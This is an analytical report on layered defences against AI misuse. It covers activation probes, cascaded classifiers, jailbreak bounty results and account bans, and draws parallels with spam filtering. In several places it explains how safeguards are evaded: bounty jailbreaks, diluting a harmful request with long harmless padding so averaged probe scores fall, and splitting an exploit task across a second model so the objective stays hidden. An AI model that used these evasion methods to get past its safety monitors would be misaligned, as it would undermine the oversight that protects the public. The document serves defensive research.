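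Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. They trained none of the classifiers on exchanges from the same attackers, and set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. With every layer included, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The best probe beat the smaller text classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

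These were stored attacks, and none of the attackers had been trying to beat this probe. Kramár and colleagues' results showed that a good score on known jailbreaks can't replace a test against new ones.

### Combining two detectors

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It then combines the two scores:

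$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange +4, the text classifier gives it −1, and the system blocks anything above zero. The final score is 2.20 − 0.45 = 1.75, so the system blocks the exchange even though the text classifier scored it as harmless. To get it through by changing only the text classifier's score, the attacker would have to lower that score to about −4.9.

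Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If two detectors miss the same 100 jailbreaks out of 1,000, the second adds nothing. If each misses 100 but their mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 jailbreaks will get past both.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by each detector's score and compared the rankings to see where their own detectors fell between these extremes. The larger text classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's. Together, the probe and text classifier also let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and clearly fewer than the two text classifiers did together. The researchers chose how to weight the detectors using the same attacks they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

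This is more surprising because the probe was trained to reproduce the scores of a text classifier, a version of Constitutional Classifiers built on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe still made different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that it uses signals that complement those the text classifiers use.

The probe may have helped for reasons other than its access to activations. It drew on Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were both fine-tuned from other, smaller models. Two detectors built in similar ways may also make similar mistakes whatever they read, so a text classifier with a different design might have added as much as the probe did. The result is good evidence for using varied detectors, but weaker evidence that activations contain information that the text doesn't.

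The cascade also limits the benefit of the text classifier making different mistakes from the probe, because the classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't pass on. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, and it can have one because a harmless exchange isn't refused just for reaching the second stage.

### Results of the attacks on each version

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack all four versions, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to find a single strategy to make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, and universal if it worked on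 all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Hours to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 (average for the four universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 (for the one universal jailbreak) |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 (average for all five) |
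| Production system: probe and text classifier | about 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 (for the only one) |

The last column mixes different measures, so 100 hours for the exchange classifier doesn't mean that it was three times as hard to break as the production system. Its other vulnerability took less than 30 hours to find. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. They made about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that many of them relied on scripts.

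Most of the improvement came before Anthropic added any probe. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half when the text classifier began to read requests and replies together. It fell by a further 42% between the cascade of text classifiers and the production system, but that drop is based on very few cases. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the text-only cascade, the expected number of high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would have been 1.7. Assuming attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 48%. Even at the first generation's rate, it would have been about 12%. The figures are therefore consistent with the probe having reduced the rate or having had no effect.

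Anthropic also changed other things between rounds. It replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades and revised the rewards. It used the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first round, Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model made little difference to the first comparison, because earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered more.

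A bounty programme also reaches only some of the people who might attack a system. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of text classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no such result for the production system. The lack of a universal jailbreak there would be more reassuring if such experts had tried and failed to find one.

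All of these results come from the company that built the system and cover a narrow set of weapons questions. The clearest gain from the probe is that the production system needs about an eighth of the computation of the text-only cascade. On these figures, it is not obviously easier to break. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that price a company can screen every token of every conversation, which is much harder to justify with a large text classifier.

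### Cybersecurity safeguards in 2026

Anthropic has since used the same design against a different kind of misuse, harmful cybersecurity requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for these requests and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model trained as a classifier. The probe's result also counts toward the final decision, as in the earlier system. The training data included attacks by Anthropic's automated systems and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps.

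Attackers in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. The model had the same text classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on its own activations. The attackers found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. A private programme aimed at Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

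Anthropic points out that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Its own automated attacker, which could go back, completed 73% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its normal safeguards. Anthropic's stricter setting for Fable 5 could account for much of the drop.

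Testers with more freedom made faster progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one. The institute warned against using these times to measure how robust the safeguards are, because it was still adapting its methods and hadn't finished testing. Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. Kramár and colleagues' probe also stopped known attacks but was less effective against new ones.

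*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) likewise found that fixed disguises almost never worked and that most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same two stages, but the probe now passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. In the June document, it passed on suspicious traffic. If the change is more than loose phrasing, it strengthens the argument from understanding. A user can leave out the purpose of a request, but the model can hardly answer without recognising its subject, so a probe that detects the subject should be harder to evade than one that detects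 bad intent. The second stage then has to separate harmful requests from the many legitimate ones about security.

Tests of Fable 5.1 also show a limit of that argument. Trajectory Labs, a company hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by also using a second, less capable model. In those sessions, the testers asked Fable 5.1 only for pieces of work that Anthropic's rules allow and never showed it the overall objective. When they stated the objective, the safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic believes that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the sessions did little harm, but a detector that reads activations still can't find a purpose that the model never had to infer.

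In the Fable 5 document, Anthropic says it expects these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

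## The view that filters never did most of the work

Email stayed usable even though spammers could often get past content filters. One explanation is that the filter was only a small part of the defence. Mail providers also kept records of who sent spam, made senders prove which domain they were writing from, and refused mail from computers with a bad history. These measures made spam more expensive to send, and each message earned too little to cover much of an increase. If that explanation is right, it may not matter much whether a detector analyses words or activations, and how an AI company handles the account behind a flagged request could matter more.

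### Judging the sender

Bradley Taylor of Google described Gmail's method in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006). Gmail first had to establish which domain a message really came from, because anyone can type a false address into the "From" line. One check was the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), in which a domain's owner publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The other was DomainKeys, the forerunner of today's DKIM standard, in which the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. Few domains had adopted either in 2006, so Gmail also guessed whether the sending machine belonged to the domain. According to a summary in a Boston Linux & Unix mailing-list post, *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam.

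The next step is to give each domain a reputation from 0 to 100. In simplified form,

$$\text{reputation}=100\times\frac{\text{non-spam messages from the domain}}{\text{all messages from the domain}}$$

The counts come from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, and from Gmail's automatic classification of earlier mail. A domain with 9,700 good messages out of 10,000 would score 97. With thresholds of, say, 5 and 80, Gmail blocks all mail from domains that score below 5 and delivers all mail from domains that score above 80. Only mail from domains in between goes to a statistical filter.

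Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, quotes Taylor's findings in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007), a blog post arguing that businesses shouldn't have to pay for reliable delivery. According to the quoted passage, spammers' domains clustered around zero and legitimate ones between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, enough for Gmail to whitelist it.

Reputation lets Gmail block "Free prize tonight" without also blocking a friend's note about the school fair, which the made-up filter in the first section couldn't do. If the friend's domain has a reputation of 97 and the spammer's has 2, Gmail delivers the note and blocks the spam. Adding "agenda" and "regards" no longer helps the spammer, because those words don't change the domain's reputation.

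But about 60% of spam came from senders that Gmail couldn't authenticate, so domain reputation didn't help with that spam. The content classifier also supplied some of the counts used to calculate reputation, so the two defences weren't independent. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a system that combined reputations for domains and network addresses with hand-written rules, clustering and a learned classifier.

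Spammers also borrowed good reputations by creating thousands of accounts on free email services, whose outgoing mail passes authentication and comes from a reputable domain. To open them, they paid people to solve the picture puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups, or tricked people into solving them. The email service had to catch spammers among its own customers. Taylor and colleagues found this harder than blocking incoming spam, partly because the service often doesn't learn how the message was finally classified. An AI company is in much the same position, since the people it wants to stop are its own users.

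### Rules for bulk senders

Google later began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024 it introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require these bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and a third standard, DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that fails the checks. Their marketing messages must also let the recipient unsubscribe with one click.

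Google also withholds help with delivery problems from bulk senders when users report more than 0.3% of their mail as spam. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, that is about 15 complaints. Similar requirements apply to mail for Yahoo and AOL accounts, according to *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, the City of Montreal's guidance for its own mailers. In November 2025, Gmail stepped up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections for messages that fail its requirements (Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*).

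tech360.tv reports Google's results for 2024 as a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer. That isn't the same as a fall in spam. A spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly, and in 2006 two-fifths of spam already passed Gmail's checks. Authentication mainly makes it harder to hide behind somebody else's domain. Spammers who have to use their own will soon ruin its reputation and need another.

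Google gives its filters much of the credit for stopping spam. SiliconANGLE (2023) relays its statement that Gmail's AI-powered defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Google explains elsewhere that its AI-driven filters look at network addresses, domains, authentication and user reports. The 99.9% therefore includes the effect of sender reputation and doesn't show how much spam Gmail would catch from the words alone. This evidence doesn't establish that content filters "never did most of the work", but it does show that Gmail had stopped relying on them alone by 2006.

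### What a spam message earns

A spammer pays to send every message but earns only from the few recipients who buy something. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how few do. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, by running eight of the machines that relayed instructions from its operators. They changed the links in the outgoing messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised site, which recorded visits and attempts to buy but took no card details.

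The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy and covered 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Those 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, and each one took about 12.4 million messages. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted only 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign might have earned about $7,000 a day. They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns.

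More than three-quarters of the messages were never accepted by a mail server. Some addresses didn't exist, and some servers refused mail from blacklisted computers. Most email domains accepted less mail from a hijacked computer once it had appeared on a widely used blacklist, although other effects of heavy spamming may have contributed. This supports the view that measures and conditions outside the filter stopped much of the spam. The results from the researchers' own test accounts fit that view less well. Gmail accepted much of the spam and then moved it to the junk folder, so only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox. Gmail therefore did a great deal of filtering after acceptance, though the figures don't separate the effect of a message's words from that of its sender.

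To see what better filtering does to profit, let $N$ be the number of messages sent, $d$ the share delivered, $s$ the number of sales per delivered message, $m$ the spammer's earnings per sale and $k$ the cost of sending one message. Leaving out fixed costs,

$$\text{profit}=N\,(d\,s\,m-k)$$

A better filter lowers $d$, but the spammer still pays $k$ for every message. In the Storm campaign, revenue was $7.86 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues assumed that about half would go to the programme running the pharmacy, which leaves the spammer $3.93. Hired senders reportedly charged a little under $80 per million at the time, about twenty times the spammer's share. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves, at a cost per message that outsiders didn't know. The sending costs in the next table are invented.

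| Cost of sending a million messages | Profit per million | Profit if delivery halves | Profit if delivery falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.93 | −$0.04 | −$1.61 |
| $0.50 | $3.43 | $1.46 | −$0.11 |
| $0.10 | $3.83 | $1.86 | $0.29 |

A small improvement in a filter can halve the spam that gets through. Raising the share blocked from 98% to 99% cuts the share delivered from 2% to 1%, which halves the spammer's sales. If sending costs $2, that turns a healthy profit into a small loss.

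When sending a million messages costs ten cents, the spammer can make up for a better filter by sending twice as many. Two million messages now make a profit of $3.73, almost as much as one million did before. Kanich and colleagues note that content filters did push spammers to send more. A better filter may therefore do little to a spammer who sends almost for free, but it can make spamming unprofitable for one who has to keep replacing blacklisted computers. The higher cost isn't enough on its own either, because at $2 per million and the original delivery rate the spammer still makes money, so the blacklist and the filter are each more effective when used together.

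### Three banks

Spammers also need web addresses, web servers, goods to sell and a way to take payment. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for which of these would be hardest to replace in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and visited the advertised sites. They sorted the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software by the sales programme behind them, then placed more than a hundred orders and traced the payments to the banks that received them.

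Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. One of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. A spammer could buy a new domain name for under a dollar, or a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10, but opening a merchant account with a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks would accept such business. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

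Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. They expected political difficulties and hadn't tested the idea. Their study identifies a promising place to intervene, but it doesn't show that pressure on banks had already contained spam. It also suggests a useful way to assess any defence, which is to ask how much money and effort the attacker would need to replace what the defender takes away.

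Spammers had little money to absorb such costs. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) used this infiltration research to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, before expenses. They put the cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. They add that this cost would have been much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology, and caution that many proposed remedies ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

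### Accounts on AI services

People normally need an account to use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and the company can treat that account much as Gmail treated a sending domain. Checking a user's identity is like authenticating a sender, giving approved specialists access is like whitelisting, and banning a user is like blacklisting. This comparison is an inference, but AI companies have adopted all three measures.

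In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes a replacement account harder to get. In February 2026, the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant to let people who verify their identity do defensive security work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since early 2024. The next month, Google reported that it had disabled accounts belonging to state-linked groups that misused Gemini, and had used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

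In Anthropic's best-known case, also from 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in September that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. The group targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. The safeguards on individual replies hadn't prevented the intrusions, and the investigation ended the group's use of those accounts only after some of the damage had happened.

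An account's history can reveal misuse that no single request does. In the made-up spam filter, a score of 2.20 was enough to block a message. Suppose a user makes ten requests that each score 0.5. None would trigger a refusal, but if each is independent evidence, the account's total is 5. But a legitimate security researcher could reach the same total, which is one reason for companies to verify such people in advance and to investigate before they ban anyone.

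Later review can also use methods that are too slow to run during a conversation. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues tested come too late to stop a reply, but a company could use them when deciding whether to close an account.

The detector still matters because account measures on an AI service depend more on automatic detection than sender reputation did. Gmail's sender reputations drew on reports from millions of recipients who marked messages as spam, and an AI company has no such recipients. Apart from outside tips, it learns about misuse only from its own detectors and investigators, so a request that gets past all of them isn't recorded against the account.

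### When one answer is enough

The economics of spam don't apply to every kind of misuse. If a filter blocked 99% of the spam that used to get through, the spammer in the table would lose money even at ten cents per million messages and would have reason to stop, so the last 1% would disappear too. But if an internal-state detector stopped 99% of 10,000 requests for dangerous information, a hundred would still be answered. The people who got those answers would have no reason to stop, and neither would the others if trying again took almost no effort.

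The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the company closes the account after the first block and the person can't open another, the chance is 1%. In practice, companies can't be that strict, because detectors also flag harmless users, and a determined person may find another account. But a ban can still reduce the danger from a detector that misses a fixed share of requests, if new accounts are hard to get.

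Bans and detectors don't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because there is no account to close and whoever runs the model can leave the detector out. Similarly, Kanich and colleagues found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective protection against spam, so spammers could still reach people there however well Gmail filtered its mail. Those domains didn't make Gmail's inboxes worse, but harm planned with an open model can affect people who have never used one. Safeguards on a company's service can prevent harm only when the user needs something that the available open models can't provide.

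An answer may also be of little use without materials, equipment and skill. For a biological weapon, a supplier who refuses to sell a dangerous material could play the same role as the bank that refuses a payment. This control works no matter which model gave the answer.

### When a project needs many answers

A detector that looks weak when tested on single requests could still be quite effective against a long project, and many kinds of serious misuse require more than one answer. Someone planning a cyberattack has to find weaknesses, write and test code, and correct what goes wrong, which can take hundreds of requests. Suppose the detector and later review together catch only 10% of harmful requests, and each request is caught or missed independently of the others. A single harmful request then has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that all 50 requests in a project go unnoticed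 is about 0.5%.

Detection at that rate has little effect if the only penalty is having to sign up again. Somebody who keeps the finished pieces after each ban and continues from another account would lose five or six accounts, on average, before completing the 50 requests. That is a nuisance if accounts are free, but a real obstacle if each one requires a different person's identity document, though probably less of one for a state-sponsored group than for somebody working alone. As with the banks that served spammers, the effect of a ban depends on how hard the account is to replace.

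The independence assumption also makes the defender's chances look better than they are. An attacker who finds a disguise that works once will use it again, and in the extreme case all 50 requests get through as easily as the first. This is why a universal jailbreak is much more serious than a single success. Still, even a reliable disguise can make the answers worse, and each further use is another chance for it to be caught in later review.

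Repeated detection works best when one company sees the whole project. Trajectory Labs' testers got a complete working exploit only by giving some of the work to a second, less capable model. If the second model belongs to another company, neither company has the full record, and if it runs on the attacker's own computer, no company has a record of that part. Email providers had less of this problem because spammers left evidence in the mailboxes of the millions of strangers they wrote to.

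## Whether harmless text can hide a harmful request

A company can't refuse a harmful request, or act against the account behind it, if its detector misses the request. Spammers often got their messages past filters by adding harmless text. Users of a language model can hide a request the same way, with far more room for padding, since some models accept about a million tokens at once. Padding should also work against internal-state detectors if they share the spam filters' weakness. But it should fail if reading internal state removes that weakness, because the model still has to find the request before it can answer.

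### Why harmless words work against a sum

The good-word attack exploits the way a filter adds up evidence from the words in a message. The spammer keeps the suspicious words and adds innocent ones until the total score falls below the threshold. If a message scores $s$ above the threshold and each added word lowers the score by $g$ on average, the spammer needs to add about $s/g$ words. This works for any message, however suspicious, if the spammer knows enough good words and has room for them.

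Adding up evidence makes sense when nobody is manipulating it. A message that mentions both a free prize and next week's agenda may well come from a colleague. But a spammer can add an agenda to any message without changing the offer. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in hate speech. Adding hateful words to an ordinary comment makes it hate speech, but a hateful comment can remain hateful after ordinary words are added. Similarly, a harmful question to a language model is just as harmful when fifty pages of harmless text follow it, although a detector that adds or averages evidence may give it a much lower score.

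### Guessing which words are good

Lowd and Meek call an attack passive when the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words will help. They tested such guesses on their two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they had trained on the half-million messages from Hotmail users. To make the filters comparable, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

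A few words were very useful to a spammer. The best one in the maximum-entropy filter had a weight of −0.63, so adding it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap, while the best one in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of only −0.13. Such words were hard to find, and Lowd and Meek compared three ways to look for them.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
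|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam to a naive Bayes filter. About 132 of them would have doubled the median spam's distance above the filter's threshold. Many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so unusual words had become a sign of spam.

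The third method worked much better and needed only public material. Lowd and Meek built word lists by comparing a month of spam from an online archive with four collections of ordinary English: news articles, other written English, speech and messages from Usenet discussion groups. Getting half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes took 112 words from the news list, which was the best of the four, and 257 from the Usenet list, which was the worst. Against maximum entropy, the Usenet list was the best, at 149 words, and the news list was the worst, at 735. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words from the speech list to get half of the blocked spam past either one.

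These numbers are estimates that Lowd and Meek calculated from the weights. They also depend on the threshold, which wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. When they briefly tried a threshold that blocked only 5% of legitimate mail, the filters were easier to beat. Spammers who could test words on the filter needed far fewer words to get past it.

Wittel and Wu had earlier run a smaller test on two working filters, reported in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They made 1,000 versions of one short spam message for each number of random words they added. When they added 100 common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 versions as legitimate and labeled the rest unsure. With 100 words from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate and labeled 978 unsure. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version of both kinds, and the common words made the message look more like spam.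 Wittel and Wu suspected that some sequences of added words resembled spam to CRM114.

Four hundred random dictionary words got most versions past SpamBayes, but in Lowd and Meek's test random words made things worse for the spammer. Whether a word helps therefore depends on the filter and the mail it was trained on. This helps the defender somewhat, because a spammer without feedback may choose badly. But in both studies, even a fairly crude guess based on ordinary English got past at least one filter.

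The same attack works on detectors that do more than add up fixed word weights. Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate-speech detectors, five of them neural networks, by adding 10 to 50 harmless words to hateful comments. They scored the detectors with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hateful comments or flags ordinary ones. Adding common English words lowered one network's F1 from 0.70 to 0.27 and another's from 0.76 to 0.64. Adding words typical of the harmless comments in each detector's training data instead lowered the two scores to 0.15 and 0.50.

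Only one detector was almost unaffected. Most of the non-hateful comments in its training data were offensive, so adding harmless words to a hateful comment didn't make it look much more like them. This suggests the weakness comes partly from the training examples. If harmless words appear mostly in harmless examples, a detector, whether a simple sum or a neural network, can learn to treat those words as evidence of harmlessness.

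### Judging each part separately

A filter could look for the padding itself, since a string of unrelated words is unusual in an email. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could get around this by copying ordinary paragraphs that contain many good words. Padding would stand out even less on an AI service, because people often paste in long reports or whole codebases for legitimate reasons.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed how the filter combines evidence instead. Their filter divides a message into parts and treats it as spam if any part is spam. If $p_i$ is the probability that part $i$ is spam, the probability for the whole message is

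$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

The product is the chance that every part is legitimate. This approach is called multiple-instance learning because the filter learns from labels on whole messages but judges several parts of each message, called instances.

The made-up filter gave "Free prize tonight agenda regards" a score of 2.12, or an 89% probability of spam, just under Graham's threshold of 90%. If the suspicious words are in one part and the innocent words in another, "free" and "prize" score 4.61, or 99%, and the other three words score −2.49, or 8%. The formula then gives 99% for the whole message, so the filter blocks it. Adding more innocent words could lower only the second part's probability, so the total would never fall below 99%.

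This protection also makes the filter more likely to flag legitimate mail. Suppose a colleague's message contains "free" and "meeting" and no other word with a weight. The ordinary filter gives it a 33% probability of spam, because "meeting" outweighs "free". When the filter judges the two words separately, the probability rises to 85%. Jorgensen and colleagues reduced this problem by training new weights for the new rule, but a filter of this kind still makes less use of words that suggest a message is legitimate.

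They sorted 36,674 emails by date and divided them into eleven groups, then trained each filter on one group and tested it on the next. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam in the test groups. In every test, they set the threshold so that 90% of the messages the filter flagged were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught with no added words | Spam caught with 500 good words in half of it |
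|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-instance, message cut into two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Multiple-instance, words grouped as suspicious, neutral or innocent | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Because half of the spam had no added words, these averages understate the attack's effect. If logistic regression still caught 98.6% of the unaltered spam, it caught only about 15% of the padded spam. By the same reasoning, the filter that grouped words by type caught about 89% of it.

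Cutting the message in half worked less well because a long enough block of good words can outweigh the spam in both halves. When the researchers scattered the good words through the message instead of adding them at the end, the share of spam this method caught fell to 50.6%. Scattering made no difference to the method that groups words by type, because it doesn't depend on where the words appear.

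Jorgensen and colleagues tested filters that ignored innocent words. The good-word attack had no effect on these filters, but at best they caught only about three-quarters of the spam. Innocent words help a filter recognise legitimate mail, and a filter that ignores them needs a stricter test for spam to avoid blocking too much legitimate mail.

The multiple-instance filter also had limits. Only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used, as might happen if a spammer had to guess. In a harsher test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave every spam message all the good words among those features. The best multiple-instance filter still caught 74% of the spam, compared with 6% for logistic regression, but it also blocked more legitimate mail. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

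### The same problem in guard models

Some AI services use a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 guard models by placing short harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia. As the full text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful passages they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 from 56% to 7%.

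Chen and colleagues tested whether guard models miss harmful passages in long inputs because of the length alone or because harmless text dilutes them. The average share caught fell from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless, but only from 85% to 68% when copies of the harmful passage filled the same space, so most of the loss came from dilution. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models that had to pick out harmful sentences. The models found fewer harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones.

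Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy much like Jorgensen and colleagues'. They cut a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each piece and flagged the whole input if it judged any piece unsafe. This method, with the piece size chosen according to the input's length, raised the average score of six guards by about 22 points across five tests. Guards that already handled long inputs well gained little.

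The main test favored this method because its filler was unlikely to cause false alarms when cut up. Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a set of guard models flagged as unsafe. They also tried filler from real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia, and the method still raised F1 by 12 to 24 points. These results are better evidence that the method catches more harmful passages without flagging too much harmless text.

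### Averages and short windows

A probe that averages its scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, as the first section explained, and a user can exploit this with surprisingly little padding. Suppose that a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score +4, that every harmless token scores −1 and that the probe fires above zero. With $m$ harmless tokens, the average is

$$\frac{50\times4-m}{50+m}$$

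Adding 200 harmless tokens lowers the average score to zero. With 950, the average is −0.75, so the request passes. As more are added, the average approaches −1, the score of the harmless tokens alone.

The running average from the first section is one remedy. Another is to average only over short windows and act on the highest result, which scores a text by its worst part, as the multiple-instance filter does. Any window of ten tokens inside the harmful request averages +4, however much text surrounds it, so the probe fires.

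Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average, in which the weights also depend on the activations. If token $j$ has score $s_j$ and weight $a_j$, the result is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j}$$

Such a probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight, which protects it up to a point. In the example, suppose each harmful token has 150 times the weight of a harmless one. The request's tokens now contribute 50 × 150 × 4 = 30,000 to the top of the fraction, so it takes 30,000 harmless tokens to cancel them. Few emails are that long, but with 900,000 harmless tokens the result is about −0.96, and the probe misses the request.

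The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study computes the weighted average over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest value:

$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}$$

A third design, MultiMax, scores each token with several separate sets of weights, called heads. It then adds up the highest token score from each head, without using windows.

To test these designs on long inputs, the researchers added related code to requests for help with cyberattacks. They put the request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last collection of code. They built harmless inputs in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, and these inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, they had trained the probes only on short inputs. They also set the thresholds without long inputs.

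| Detector | Buried harmful requests missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token weighted average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
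| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a text classifier | 55.4% | 0.2% |

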